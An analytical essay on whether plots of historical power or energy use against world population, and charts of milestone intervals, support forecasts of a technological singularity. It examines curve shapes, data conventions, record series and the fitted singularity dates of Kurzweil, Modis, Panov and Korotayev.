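# Do plots of energy or power use against population support claims about a technological singularity?

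## What the plots show and what a singularity means

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress, usually through self-improving machine intelligence, becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Some writers plot historical energy or power use against population and take the shape of the curve as evidence that a singularity is coming, or that none is.

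A typical example has world population on the horizontal axis and power, in watts, on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity by ten. The points are labeled with power sources, from human muscle and the ox at the lower left, through the waterwheel, the windmill and the steam engine, to turbines near the top. Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world* gives figures for the bottom of such a plot, about 75 W for a person at sustained work and 600 W for a draft animal. The points are in order of time, but time is on neither axis, so this is a parametric plot.

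Other versions plot the total power a society uses instead of the power of a single machine. These are different quantities, since the total also depends on how many machines or oxen the society has. The closest published plots are of this second type. In *Socio-Economic Instability and the Scaling of Energy Use with Population Size*, DeLong and Burger (2015) plotted energy use in watts against population for the world, the United States, Sweden, and England and Wales. Their points are measurements from successive years and are not labeled with technologies.

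### Energy, power and the scale of the vertical axis

Energy is the capacity to do work, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts (joules per second). *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) illustrates the difference with ten million joules, the energy in about 250 grams of petrol. Spread over roughly a day, that energy gives 100 W, the metabolic rate of a human body. Over a hundred seconds it gives 100 kW, enough for a car, and over a hundredth of a second it gives 1 GW, the power of a rocket engine. A plot of the most powerful machine of each age therefore ranks machines by how fast they release energy, so a machine can rank very high even if it supplies little energy over a year.

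Dividing yearly energy use by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives average power. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) puts the world's energy supply at 600.3 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), or about 19 terawatts (a terawatt is 10^12 watts). Its 1950 figure of 100.7 exajoules is equivalent to 3.2 terawatts. The blog Do the Math reports a similar present-day total of 18.5 terawatts, based on 8.12 billion people using 2.3 kW each (these rounded figures give 18.7). That is about 23 times the roughly 100 watts a human body uses.

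These totals are for primary energy, which is the energy in sources such as coal, oil, wood or falling water before conversion losses. *A technological capability scale* counts each unit of delivered electricity as 2.3 units of primary energy in 2025 and as 3.5 units for dates up to 1950. The same amount of delivered electricity therefore plots about a third lower in 2025 than in 1950, purely because conversion has improved.

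A prime mover is a device or animal that turns an energy source into mechanical work, such as a horse, a waterwheel or a turbine. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) uses "motive energy" for the output of prime movers together with all electricity. According to the paper, many sources confuse this with heat energy and count a unit of hydroelectric or nuclear electricity as equal to a unit of chemical energy in petroleum. The meaning of "primary energy" also varies. DeLong and Burger use it for a sum that, by their description, leaves out the waste heat of power plants. Mixing such conventions can shift a point on a plot by a factor of two or three even if the machines are unchanged. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, a factor of three is only about half a division and easy to overlook, but it can considerably change the slope over a short stretch of the curve.

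### Four kinds of curve

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate:

N(t) = N₀·e^(kt)

A series that doubles at every step runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Energy use that grows 2.3% a year increases tenfold each century. Do the Math calculates that at this rate people would need the whole output of the Sun in about 1,350 years and that of a large galaxy in about 2,500 years. These amounts are physically absurd, but they remain finite at every date.

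A logistic curve starts out almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling K:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t_m)))

Here r is the initial growth rate and t_m is the date at which N reaches half of K. With a ceiling of 100, a typical series is 3, 6, 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 89, 94, 97. The first three or four values look like steady doubling, so an observer with only those values can hardly tell the curve from an exponential.

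Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises in proportion to the size already reached:

N(t) = C / (t_s − t)

With C = 100 and time in years, the quantity is 1 a hundred years before t_s and grows at 1% a year. It reaches 2 at fifty years before t_s, 4 at twenty-five, 8 at twelve and a half, and 16 at six and a quarter, when it is growing at 16% a year. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century before t_s. At t_s, the singularity date, the formula has no finite value, and one year later it gives −100. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this equation to world population in 1960, with a singularity date in 2026.

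A power law relates two quantities directly, with no reference to time:

y = a·x^b

DeLong and Burger relate energy use E to population N by the equation E = a·N^ε, where a is a constant and ε is the scaling exponent. If ε is 2, energy use quadruples each time the population doubles. As population grows, energy use per person stays constant if ε is 1, rises if ε is greater than 1, and falls if ε is less than 1.

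The choice of axes changes how all four curves look. The horizontal axis in the table is time since a fixed starting date, except in the last row, where it is the quantity x.

| Curve | Both axes linear | Vertical axis logarithmic | Both axes logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Ever steeper | Straight line | Bends upward |
| Logistic | S-shape | Straight at first, then level | Bends upward, then levels off |
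| Hyperbolic | Long and low, then nearly vertical near t_s | Bends upward towards a vertical wall at t_s | Bends upward towards the same wall |
| Power law | Bends upward if b > 1, straight if b = 1, flattens if 0 < b < 1 | Rises ever more slowly | Straight line of slope b |

The meaning of a straight line therefore depends on the axes. With time on the horizontal axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, it shows exponential growth. On a log-log plot of energy against population, it shows only that the two are related by a power law, not how fast either grew. The same line is consistent with three different histories. If population grows exponentially, so does energy. If population follows a hyperbola, both become infinite at the same date, and if population levels off, energy does too.

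An upward bend on a logarithmic plot is also not enough to show a singularity, because growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any date. The inventor Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, found such a bend when he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by the time he wrote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the condition for a singularity. If a quantity A grows at a rate f(A), the time it needs to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from its present size upward, so a singularity date exists only when that integral is finite. For f(A) = k·A^r, the integral is finite for any r above 1, and r = 2 gives the simple hyperbola. For f(A) = A·log A, the integral diverges and growth is double exponential, as in the series 2, 4, 16, 256,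 65,536, where each term is the square of the last and every term is finite.

Plotting 1/N against time makes a hyperbola easier to recognise because it becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity date. An exponential becomes a curve that approaches zero but never reaches it. *Human Population, Power, and CO2 Dynamics* (2026) plots population and global power this way, and interprets an upward bend away from the line as a sign that hyperbolic growth has ended.

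### Two meanings of "singularity"

The infinity at t_s is a finite-time singularity in an equation, whereas a technological singularity is a claim about the world. The statistician Good (1965) reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) describes the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* as the point where "our models must be discarded", and its essence as the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil, who also charts the shrinking gaps between historical milestones, defines it as technological change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history.

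None of the three definitions requires anything to become infinite. Kurzweil writes that growth rates "remain finite", and he uses "singularity" for the part of an exponential that looks nearly vertical to people of limited understanding. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of the term. Only one, "infinite progress", matches the mathematical sense, and he found few if any people who thought it plausible. He also noted that some critics wrongly assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and dismiss it as unphysical for that reason.

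Each kind of singularity can occur without the other. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence grows along a straight line, Y = a + bt, while human intelligence stays constant. At some date the machines overtake people, which would count as a technological singularity for anyone who defines it by superhuman intelligence, even though growth never accelerated. An equation can also have a singularity date when the thing it describes only changes course. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted population and economic data with a common singularity date of 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as an abrupt transition to a new regime. They noted that population growth had peaked around 1970, some eighty years before that date, and concluded that the transition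 had already begun.

### The argument in four steps

The case for reading a coming technological singularity off an energy or population plot needs four claims:

1. The data are sound. The points measure the same thing throughout, and their dates and values are right.
2. The curve fits. A curve with a singularity date, or at least one that grows faster than exponentially, describes the points better than the alternatives do.
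3. The curve will continue, long enough to reach the extreme part on which the forecast depends.
4. The quantity plotted measures technological progress of the kind that a singularity would consist of.

The cyberneticist Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, offers an unusually complete version. He takes up a model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues in which technology T raises the number of people the Earth can support, and people in turn invent technology:

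dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

If population keeps pace with technology, so that N stays proportional to T, the second equation makes both grow at the percentage rate cN. Then dN/dt = cN², which is hyperbolic growth. According to Heylighen, the model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. This supports the second step, and the feedback from inventors to technology gives a reason to believe the fourth.

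The third step failed for population, because families became smaller and growth stopped following the curve after 1962. Heylighen accepts this but replies that the feedback has moved from the number of people to their health, education and capacity to innovate, so technology should still follow a hyperbola. That may be true, but the population curve can no longer provide evidence for it. He concedes that "human potential" is difficult to quantify, and his remaining support comes from separate series such as the speed of information transmission. *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?* reports that "techno-optimists" similarly link the population curve to a long history of innovation and extrapolate to an explosion of technological capability in the middle of this century.

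The opposite argument has the same four steps. It claims that the data are sound, that a straight line or a flattening curve fits them, that this trend will continue, and that the quantity plotted measures technological progress. It concludes that progress is not heading for a singularity. Recent data give the second step some support. *Human Population, Power, and CO2 Dynamics* fits global power with a hyperbola up to 1970 and a logistic curve from 1980, and Do the Math shows fossil fuel use per person roughly level since 1970. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, gives a reason to accept the third step: innovation in a single field often accelerates and then slows as the technology matures, and global technology as a whole might do the same.

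This version also has weaknesses in the second step. A straight line on a semi-logarithmic plot shows exponential growth, which is all that Kurzweil's nearly vertical phase requires. A straight line on the log-log plot is compatible with any kind of growth over time. Even a flattening curve is ambiguous, because one of Sandberg's nine meanings places the singularity at the inflection point of a logistic curve, where growth begins to slow, and a reader using that meaning would take the bend as the singularity itself.

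Both arguments rely on the fourth step, which can be doubted for two reasons. *Life Before Earth* (2013) objects to predicting a singularity from the trend of any single technology. It discusses computer speed, but the objection applies equally to the power of the largest turbine. *Energy requirements of the singularity* points out that progress could accelerate while energy use fell, if efficiency improved faster than activity grew. If energy does not track the relevant kind of progress, the steepness of the curve is not evidence for or against a technological singularity. In the first three steps, by contrast, a mistake in the data or the fit can defeat one argument without supporting the other.

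## The largest single power source plotted against population

### Power as a measure of progress

The American historian Henry Adams measured progress by power some sixty years before Good described an intelligence explosion. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he used world coal output as his measure. He estimated that the power people obtained from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, or grew about 7.2% a year. Part of this growth came from better engines, which he estimated had raised the power obtained from each ton three- or fourfold over that period. Six doublings are a 64-fold increase, so tonnage would have grown 16- to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

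The rest of Adams's law has much less data behind it. He wrote that a traveler in 1905 could cross the ocean with 30,000 horsepower, and he gave 234 horsepower for 1835. He got the second figure by halving 30,000 seven times, not by measurement. For the eighteenth century, he wrote, "theory may assume what it likes", and he suggested a doubling period of 25 or 50 years. He also put the growth of "forces" since 1800 at a thousandfold or more. That takes ten doublings, but he had assumed doubling every ten years only back to 1820, which gives eight doublings and a factor of 256.

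Adams expected that Americans living in 2000 would control "unlimited power", but a century of ten-year doublings multiplies power by only about a thousand. He also proposed a law of squares, in which the force of each century is the square of the last. This growth is double exponential, so it does not become infinite at any finite date. His ship example allows a rough check of the ten-year doubling. His 1905 figure was 30,000 horsepower, or 22 MW, and ten more doublings would have produced ships of about 23 GW by 2005. According to Physics World, modern ships generate up to 90 MW, about four times the 1905 figure. Adams also considered that growth might reach a limit, as a plant's does.

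The futurist J. Storrs Hall later named a curve after Henry Adams. In chapter 3 of *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2021), Hall splits the long-run trend into annual growth of 3% in population, 2% in energy efficiency and 2% in energy use per person. Together these compound to 7.2% a year, again a doubling every ten years. His chart shows only energy use per person in the United States, which followed the trend until the 1970s and then went flat.

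Starr and Rudman (1973), in *Parameters of Technological Growth*, proposed a mathematical model in which the "strength" of a technology grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the potential payoff, the priority society gives to the improvement and the resources available. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, notes that they did not quantify these influences. Their examples with data all came from the previous hundred years and included curves for the size of power sources.

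Lienhard, a mechanical engineer, wanted a longer record. He supposed that each technology improves by a fixed factor n in every thirty-year generation of engineers:

Q(t) = Q₀·n^((t − t₀)/30)

Here Q is a measured quality such as speed or accuracy, and Q₀ is its value at date t₀. The time constant, T = 30/ln n, is the number of years in which Q grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). For the accuracy of mechanical clocks, n was 1.95 from 1400 to 1920, or growth of 2.3% a year. For the efficiency of steam plants, n was 2.5, or 3.1% a year. Newer technologies improved much faster, and the speed of aircraft increased tenfold per generation.

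Lienhard concluded that technologies begun before 1832 took around forty years to improve by a factor of e, a period called the time constant. For technologies begun later, the time constant shrank by a factor of e with every 36 years that passed before they began. An established technology kept its original rate, so the acceleration came entirely from new ones. He calculated that a device invented in 1979 should improve by a factor of e every eight months. The same formula gives about nine weeks for a device invented in 2026. The time constant never reaches zero, so the formula gives no singularity date. The evidence for a break in 1832 is thin. Only four of his fourteen technologies began before then, and some of the fastest rates come from short series, such as 17 years of data on printed circuits.

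Lienhard deliberately left out the size of power sources because he wanted qualities that engineers were strongly motivated to improve, and he doubted that anyone wanted size for its own sake. He left out the span of bridges and the height of buildings for the same reason. The choice matters a great deal for steam power, because efficiency fell behind its earlier trend after about 1850, as thermodynamics and materials began to limit it, while most of the growth in the size of steam-driven machines was still to come.

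In *World History and Energy* (2004), the energy scholar Vaclav Smil collected figures for the largest single prime mover of each period, which rose from a laborer's 100 W or less to steam turbines of 1.5 GW, a 15-million-fold increase in 10,000 years. He adds that more than 99% of the rise took place in the twentieth century. This is true in watts, because the record in 1900 was 10 MW, less than 1% of 1.5 GW. On a logarithmic axis, the twentieth century accounts for only about 30% of the rise, and the nineteenth for almost as much.

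### A worked plot from published figures

Smil plotted his series against time. There seems to be no published plot of the same quantity against world population, but combining existing series gives one. The slope between two successive points on log-log axes is:

slope = log(P₂/P₁) / log(N₂/N₁)

where P is the power of the largest source and N is world population. The table below uses Smil's power ratings up to 1900. The ratings for 1976 and 1984 are from Wilson (2009), in *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies*. The last row is the Taishan nuclear plant in China, where each of the two units has a gross output of about 1.75 GW.

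*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives the two earliest populations. Those for the years 1 to 1800 are from a series by the economist Michael Kremer, who used estimates by archaeologists and anthropologists, according to Johansen and Sornette. Smil gives the figure for 1900, and the later ones are United Nations estimates.

| Date | Largest single source | Power (W) | Population (millions) | Slope from previous point | Source for power |
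|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c. 8000 BCE | Human laborer | 100 | 5 | – | Smil |
| c. 3000 BCE | Draft ox | 300 | 27 | 0.7 | Smil |
| c. 1 CE | Roman waterwheel | 2,000 | 170 | 1.0 | Smil |
| 1000 | Waterwheel | 5,000 | 265 | 2.1 | Smil |
| 1700 | Waterwheel | 8,000 | 610 | 0.6 | Smil |
| 1800 | Watt steam engine | 100,000 | 900 | 6.5 | Smil |
| 1900 | Steam or water turbine | 10 million | 1,600 | 8.0 | Smil |
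| 1976 | Nuclear unit, Germany | 1.3 billion | 4,140 | 5.1 | Wilson |
| 1984 | Nuclear unit, Ignalina, Lithuania | 1.5 billion | 4,780 | 1.0 | Wilson |
| Present | Nuclear unit, Taishan, China | 1.75 billion | 8,120 | 0.3 | Plant rating |

Between 1800 and 1900, for example, power rose by a factor of 100 and population by a factor of 1.78, so the slope is 2/0.25, or 8. The average slope over the whole table is 2.3, but a straight line would fit the points badly because the curve is fairly shallow until 1700, very steep from then until 1976, and shallow again afterwards.

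Each slope is the record's growth rate divided by the population's, so a change in either rate can change it. In the nineteenth century the record grew about 4.7% a year and population about 0.6%. From 1900 to 1976 the record grew faster, at 6.6% a year, but population growth had risen to 1.3%, so the slope fell from 8.0 to 5.1. The curve therefore bends downward because population growth sped up, even though the largest machines were growing fastest in this period, and the bend is not evidence of a slowdown in technology.

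The slopes also depend heavily on uncertain population estimates. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* gives one billion people at the end of the pre-industrial era. Using that number for 1800, instead of Kremer's 900 million, lowers the slope before 1800 from 6.5 to 5.1 and raises the slope after it from 8.0 to 9.8. The dates of the machines are uncertain as well. Smil reports 10 MW turbines by 1900, while Wilson puts the largest steam turbines at 5 to 10 MW in 1910.

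The plot does not establish that population and machine power drive each other. Visualizing Energy says population and output grew "hand-in-hand" with the power and number of machines. But Smil points out that China's population tripled to about 475 million between 1700 and 1900 without any major change in its prime movers. That increase was roughly a third of the world's population growth in that period. The population on the horizontal axis therefore includes many people who had nothing to do with the machines on the vertical axis.

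### How a record series behaves

A record series keeps only the largest value reached so far:

M(t) = the largest P(s) at any date s up to t

M rises only when someone builds a more powerful machine, and it never falls. Lithuania closed the Ignalina plant at the end of 2009, but the closure did not change the 1984 point.

Long standstills are normal in a series of records, even when the underlying process doesn't change. If the power of each new machine were drawn at random from a fixed distribution, with no underlying progress, the nth machine would have a one in n chance of setting a record. A thousand machines would then set between seven and eight records on average, more than half of them among the first fifty machines. A plot of these records would look like rapid early progress followed by stagnation.

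The record can also rise simply because there are more machines. If the share of machines more powerful than x falls as x^(−α), and the number of machines is proportional to population N, the power of the largest one grows roughly as N^(1/α). This gives a straight line on log-log axes even without any improvement in technology. The effect could explain some of the shallow stretches in the table, but it is unlikely to explain the steep one, because a slope of 5 would require α to be 0.2, and a tenth of all machines would then be at least 100,000 times as powerful as the smallest.

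The record also depends on very few machines, which may be far from typical. Watt's engines averaged about 20 kW, a fifth of the peak in the table. According to Wilson, the average new coal-fired steam turbine in the 1960s had a capacity of 125 MW, a tenth of the 1976 record. Leaving out Ignalina would remove the 1984 step, and the next step in Wilson's figures would be a 1.4 GW coal-fired unit in Ohio in 1991.

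Once another technology has taken the lead, improvements in the old one no longer appear in the series. Smil (2017), in *Preindustrial Prime Movers and Fuels*, credits the Lady Isabella, a nineteenth-century iron waterwheel, with more than 400 kW. That is fifty times the power of the best wheel of 1700, but steam engines had overtaken waterwheels by then. New technologies are also missing from the series at first, because they usually start small. The most powerful gas turbine of 1960 produced only 20 MW, about a tenth of the output of most steam turbine generators, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Gas turbines have become by far the best choice*.

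### What counts as one source

Smil's series gives the power of individual animals and machines, but people have always been able to get more power by using several at once. He notes that a gang of 20 to 100 adults could sustain 1.5 to 8 kW. In 1586, Domenico Fontana used 900 men and 75 horses to raise an obelisk in St. Peter's Square in Rome. At 75 W per man and 600 W per horse, they could supply about 110 kW, slightly more than the 1800 steam engine in the table. If a coordinated team counts as one source, most of the steep rise in the eighteenth century disappears.

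Power stations raise the same problem. The first Niagara Falls powerhouse had generators of 5,000 horsepower each (3.7 MW), and the company's two powerhouses had a total capacity of 110,000 horsepower (82 MW) by 1904, according to *Steam Revolution* (2024). The point for this site would be more than twenty times as high on a plot of whole stations as on a plot of single generators.

The next table shows how the choice affects the most recent part of the curve by comparing the record standing in 1976 with the present one. Population rose from 4.14 to 8.12 billion over that period. Rocket power here means the kinetic power of the exhaust, half the thrust times the exhaust speed.

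| What counts as a source | Record in 1976 | Present record | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generating unit | 1.3 GW (Germany) | 1.75 GW (Taishan) | 0.4 |
| A whole power station | 6 GW (Krasnoyarsk, Siberia) | 22.5 GW (Three Gorges, China) | 2.0 |
| A rocket | 44 GW (Saturn V) | About 120 GW (Starship) | 1.5 |
| A nuclear explosion | About 2 × 10²³ W (Soviet test, 1961) | The same | 0 |

The power of the largest power station has grown about as fast as the square of population since 1976, while the power of the largest explosion has not grown at all. Neither result is much evidence of the quality of the machines. The main turbines at Three Gorges are 700 MW each, less than half the size of a Taishan unit, and the station holds the record because it has 32 of them. The slope for rockets depends on whether failures count. The Soviet N1 was more powerful than the Saturn V but failed on all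 four of its flights between 1969 and 1972, and including it would lower the slope to about 0.9.

The explosion is the most extreme case because power depends on how quickly energy is released. The 1961 bomb released about 50 megatons in its test, not the 100 megatons Smil gives, which was its design yield. If the release took about a microsecond, its power was some hundred trillion times that of the largest generating unit, but one Taishan unit delivers the same energy in just under four years. Smil restricts his main series to prime movers that deliver sustained power, which excludes bombs and, on most readings, rockets that burn for a few minutes. This restriction is sensible for a history of useful work. Adding a rocket or a bomb at the end of such a series changes the definition partway along, which can make the curve rise sharply.

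### The largest generating unit since the 1970s

According to Wilson's figures, the largest nuclear unit grew from 50 MW in 1956 to 1.3 GW twenty years later, about 18% a year. The largest unit of any kind has since grown by only about a third, while population has nearly doubled. Airliners followed a similar course. Wilson measures their size as passengers multiplied by range. On this measure, the Boeing 747-300 of 1983 was about nine times as large as the first 707 of 1958, but the Airbus A380 of 2007 was only 20% larger than the 747-300.

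There are economic reasons for this pattern, though it can also be interpreted as a stall in power technology. According to *Soviet Energy Technologies*, engineers wanted larger units because these need less metal and smaller buildings per kilowatt of capacity. This partly answers Lienhard, since larger units can be worth building to reduce cost. The same source also notes that larger generators are harder to cool and that turbines with more stages and parts are less reliable. According to *Modern Power Systems*, the cost per kilowatt levels off near the largest attainable size and can rise. Engineers who care about cost would then stop increasing the size of units, whether or not they knew how to build bigger ones.

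A bigger generating unit also makes the rest of the grid more expensive to run, because the operator needs enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of the largest unit. Flexibility also became more valuable. IEEE Spectrum reports that the blackout in the northeastern United States in November 1965 drew attention to gas turbines, which can reach full load within minutes. Slow growth in demand and high fuel prices delayed their spread, but by 1990 they made up almost half of new American capacity. Verrier, Chay and Gabion (2009) write that local resources, public opinion and carbon emissions also influence unit size.

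Several other measures of the technology did not flatten, which suggests that the technology itself had not stalled. The best combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, now convert more than 60% of their fuel's energy, compared with about 40% for the best plants that use steam alone. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* shows the maximum generally rising throughout that period. Efficiency cannot rise much further, since even a perfect plant would be less than twice as efficient as one at 60%. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, used measures without such a low ceiling, including watts per kilogram, per liter and per dollar. They found that energy technologies improved by 3 to 13% a year over more than a century, with no clear sign of saturation.

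These results are strong evidence that the flat end of the curve does not reflect a general halt in power technology. The progress they show is still slow compared with information technology, which Koh and Magee found to improve by 19 to 37% a year. Slow growth in electricity demand is a less clear alternative explanation than the cost of large turbines, because an advocate of the stagnation view could treat it as a symptom of stagnation. The size of the largest generating unit cannot settle that disagreement, since both sides would expect it to stay nearly level.

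## How past technologies are chosen, named and dated

Anyone who plots power or energy against population has to decide which technologies to include, which to merge under one label, and which moment in a technology's history to use as its date. The typical plot includes the windmill, but the table of the largest machines leaves it out and goes from the waterwheel directly to the steam engine. Similar choices shape the charts of historical milestones that Kurzweil and others use to argue for a singularity. Several people have published their full lists, so readers can check how much these choices matter.

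Merging several events into one milestone changes the spacing of the points. Kurzweil's *The Six Epochs* (2005) plots the computer and the personal computer as separate events. The physicist Theodore Modis combined radio, electricity, the automobile and the airplane into a single milestone in 1900, "modern physics", in a list reprinted in Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. Merging can also distort dates. Modis grouped the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, with the first trees and reptiles, and dated the whole group to 430 million years ago. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov, in a separate list, dated the Cambrian explosion to 590 to 510 million years ago. Modis dated the group that includes the extinction of the dinosaurs to 54.6 million years ago, while Panov dated the extinction to 66 million years ago, the accepted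 figure.

Even a single compiler's dates can change. Modis's 2003 list, which Korotayev reprints, puts the emergence of *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire at 325,000 years ago. His 2026 paper, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, puts fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000, reversing their order.

### Four dates for the steam engine

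Published dates for the steam engine, or for the industrial revolution it powered, span more than a century. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, by the computer scientist Schmidhuber, dates the first steam engines to about 1720, close to Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712. Modis's older list has 1775, about when James Watt's improved engine entered commercial use, and his newer list has 1800. Panov chose 1830–1840, when steam power had spread through mechanized industry.

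The table below shows how a plot of power against population changes when only the engine's date changes. The power stays at 100 kW, the figure for a Watt engine in 1800. The populations assume steady growth from 610 million in 1700 to 900 million in 1800 and 1.2 billion in 1850. One slope runs from the 8 kW waterwheel of 1700 to the engine, and the other runs from the engine to the 10 MW turbine of 1900.

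| Event | Date | Population (millions) | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's first engine | 1712 | 640 | 54 | 5.0 |
| Watt's first commercial engines | 1776 | 820 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Watt engine at 100 kW | 1800 | 900 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Widespread industrial use | 1835 | 1,100 | 4.3 | 12.3 |

Changing the steam engine's date from 1712 to 1835 moves its point right by only about a quarter of a division on the logarithmic axis, but reduces the slope leading up to it by a factor of more than twelve. With the earlier date, power seems to rise sharply and then more slowly, whereas with the later date its growth seems to speed up after the steam engine.

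The 1712 row combines Newcomen's date with the power of a much later machine, an easy mistake when a point stands for a named technology. Newcomen's first engine delivered about 4 kW, half as much as the best waterwheel of 1700. Plotted at that power, it would make the curve dip, and a series limited to record-setting machines would leave it out. Taking the date and the power from the same machine removes this error, but the compiler still has to choose which machine to use.

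### Kurzweil's chart and the curves fitted to it

Kurzweil's chart plots time to the next event against time before the present, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line. The time to the next event is two billion years for the origin of life and fourteen years for the personal computer. A second chart combines fifteen lists of key events, and a third shows 28 "canonical milestones" that Modis made by merging identical, similar or related events.

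Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, but Korotayev showed that a hyperbola describes it much better. He turned each interval into a rate by taking its reciprocal, so that an interval of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones a year. Panov had already done the same with his own list. Korotayev then fitted this equation to both lists:

y = C / (t_s − t)^β

Here y is the rate of milestones at date t, and C and β are constants. The table compares his results with two other fits. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for.

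| Fit | Milestones | Result | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korotayev, Modis's list | 27, from the Milky Way to the Internet | t_s = 2029, C = 2.054, β = 1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Korotayev, Panov's list | 20, from the origin of life to 1991 | t_s = 2027, C = 1.886, β = 1.01 | 0.9991 |
| Panov, his own list | 20, the same | t_s = 2004 | – |
| Modis, newer list | 13, from fire to the Internet | No singularity date; a peak about now | 0.980 |

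A list of 27 milestones has only 26 intervals, and one of 20 has 19. Because β is almost exactly 1, both of Korotayev's curves are simple hyperbolas. If C is 2, the next milestone arrives when half the time remaining until t_s has passed. On the curve for Modis's list, milestones occur about once per millennium around 29 CE and once per century around 1829.

Panov treated his dates as a geometric series, in which each interval is shorter than the last by a constant factor. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev 2017) gives this factor as 2.67. Different methods produced singularity dates 23 years apart from the same events.

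Modis reached the opposite conclusion from very similar data. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then

ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is a constant and ΔT is the interval. This is Korotayev's rate under another name. Modis plots it against the number of the milestone instead of its date, and fits a bell-shaped curve that peaks between the Internet and AI. He calls the method approximate. His assumption is also hard to test, because a longer gap makes a milestone more important by definition.

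Korotayev interprets the date as a sign of an inflection point, after which global development slows, so he does not expect a runaway acceleration either. He argues that this slowdown began some decades ago, as did the slowdown in population growth.

### Why the line is so straight

Part of the straight line on Kurzweil's chart is simple arithmetic. If one milestone happened x years ago and the next one x′ years ago, the time to the next event is

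y = x − x′ = x·(1 − x′/x)

and on logarithmic axes

log y = log x + log(1 − x′/x)

In Modis's list, log x varies by more than 8, while the last term stays between about −0.5 and 0 because the gap from each milestone to the next is between a third and nine-tenths of the time left until 2000. The two axes therefore show nearly the same number, so the points must lie close to a line with a slope of 1.

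This would not happen with every list, since events at equal intervals would give a flat line. The line slopes when a list has roughly as many entries for the last hundred years as for the rest of the last thousand, and as many again for the rest of the last ten thousand. Modis's list has about three entries for each tenfold increase in age. Even 27 dates drawn at random from this distribution, between ten billion years ago and five years ago, would give an R² of about 0.97. The real lists fit better because their milestones are spread more evenly across the powers of ten than random dates would be. Merging neighboring events could produce some of this evenness, since it removes the shortest gaps.

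The high R² is also poor evidence for the singularity date, t_s. Moving t_s by 20 years changes the time between an event and t_s by only about 1% if the event was 2,000 years ago, and by far less for older events. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the last four intervals in Modis's list and the last three in Panov's.

A rough calculation shows how unstable such a date is. Suppose that the last three milestones are separated by intervals d₁ and d₂, and that later intervals keep shrinking in the same ratio. The series then ends

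d₂² / (d₁ − d₂)

years after the last milestone. Modis's milestones of 1775, 1900 and 1950 give an end date of 1983, while those of 1900, 1950 and 1995 give 2400. Panov's last three, in 1835, 1950 and 1991, give 2014. Moving his 1835 milestone to Modis's date of 1775 brings this forward to about 2004. Panov's 1991 entry is the collapse of the Communist bloc, together with the globalization of information. Replacing it with AI in 2023, the latest milestone in Modis's newer list, postpones the end date to about 2150.

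### Whether independent lists agree

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that he had picked events to suit his thesis. He replied that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", because lists from many sources show the same acceleration. His sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". He wrote that different authors chose different events and dates, which thickened the line but left the trend clear.

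The fifteen lists are less independent than this suggests. Kurzweil took them from Modis, who had described his data in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) as thirteen sets from a variety of scientific sources. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) explained that he had researched fourteen sets and that two were not independent, because the other twelve had strongly influenced them. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied one of the two without dates, and Modis added the dates himself. The other consisted of Modis's own guesses. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

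That leaves at most twelve independent lists, some of them weak. One came from an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class. Only Sagan's calendar covered the whole period from the big bang to the Internet with its own dates. Most of the others covered the period their authors specialized in, so a combined chart mixes different standards of importance. A specialist in early humans will list events that a historian of the whole universe would leave out.

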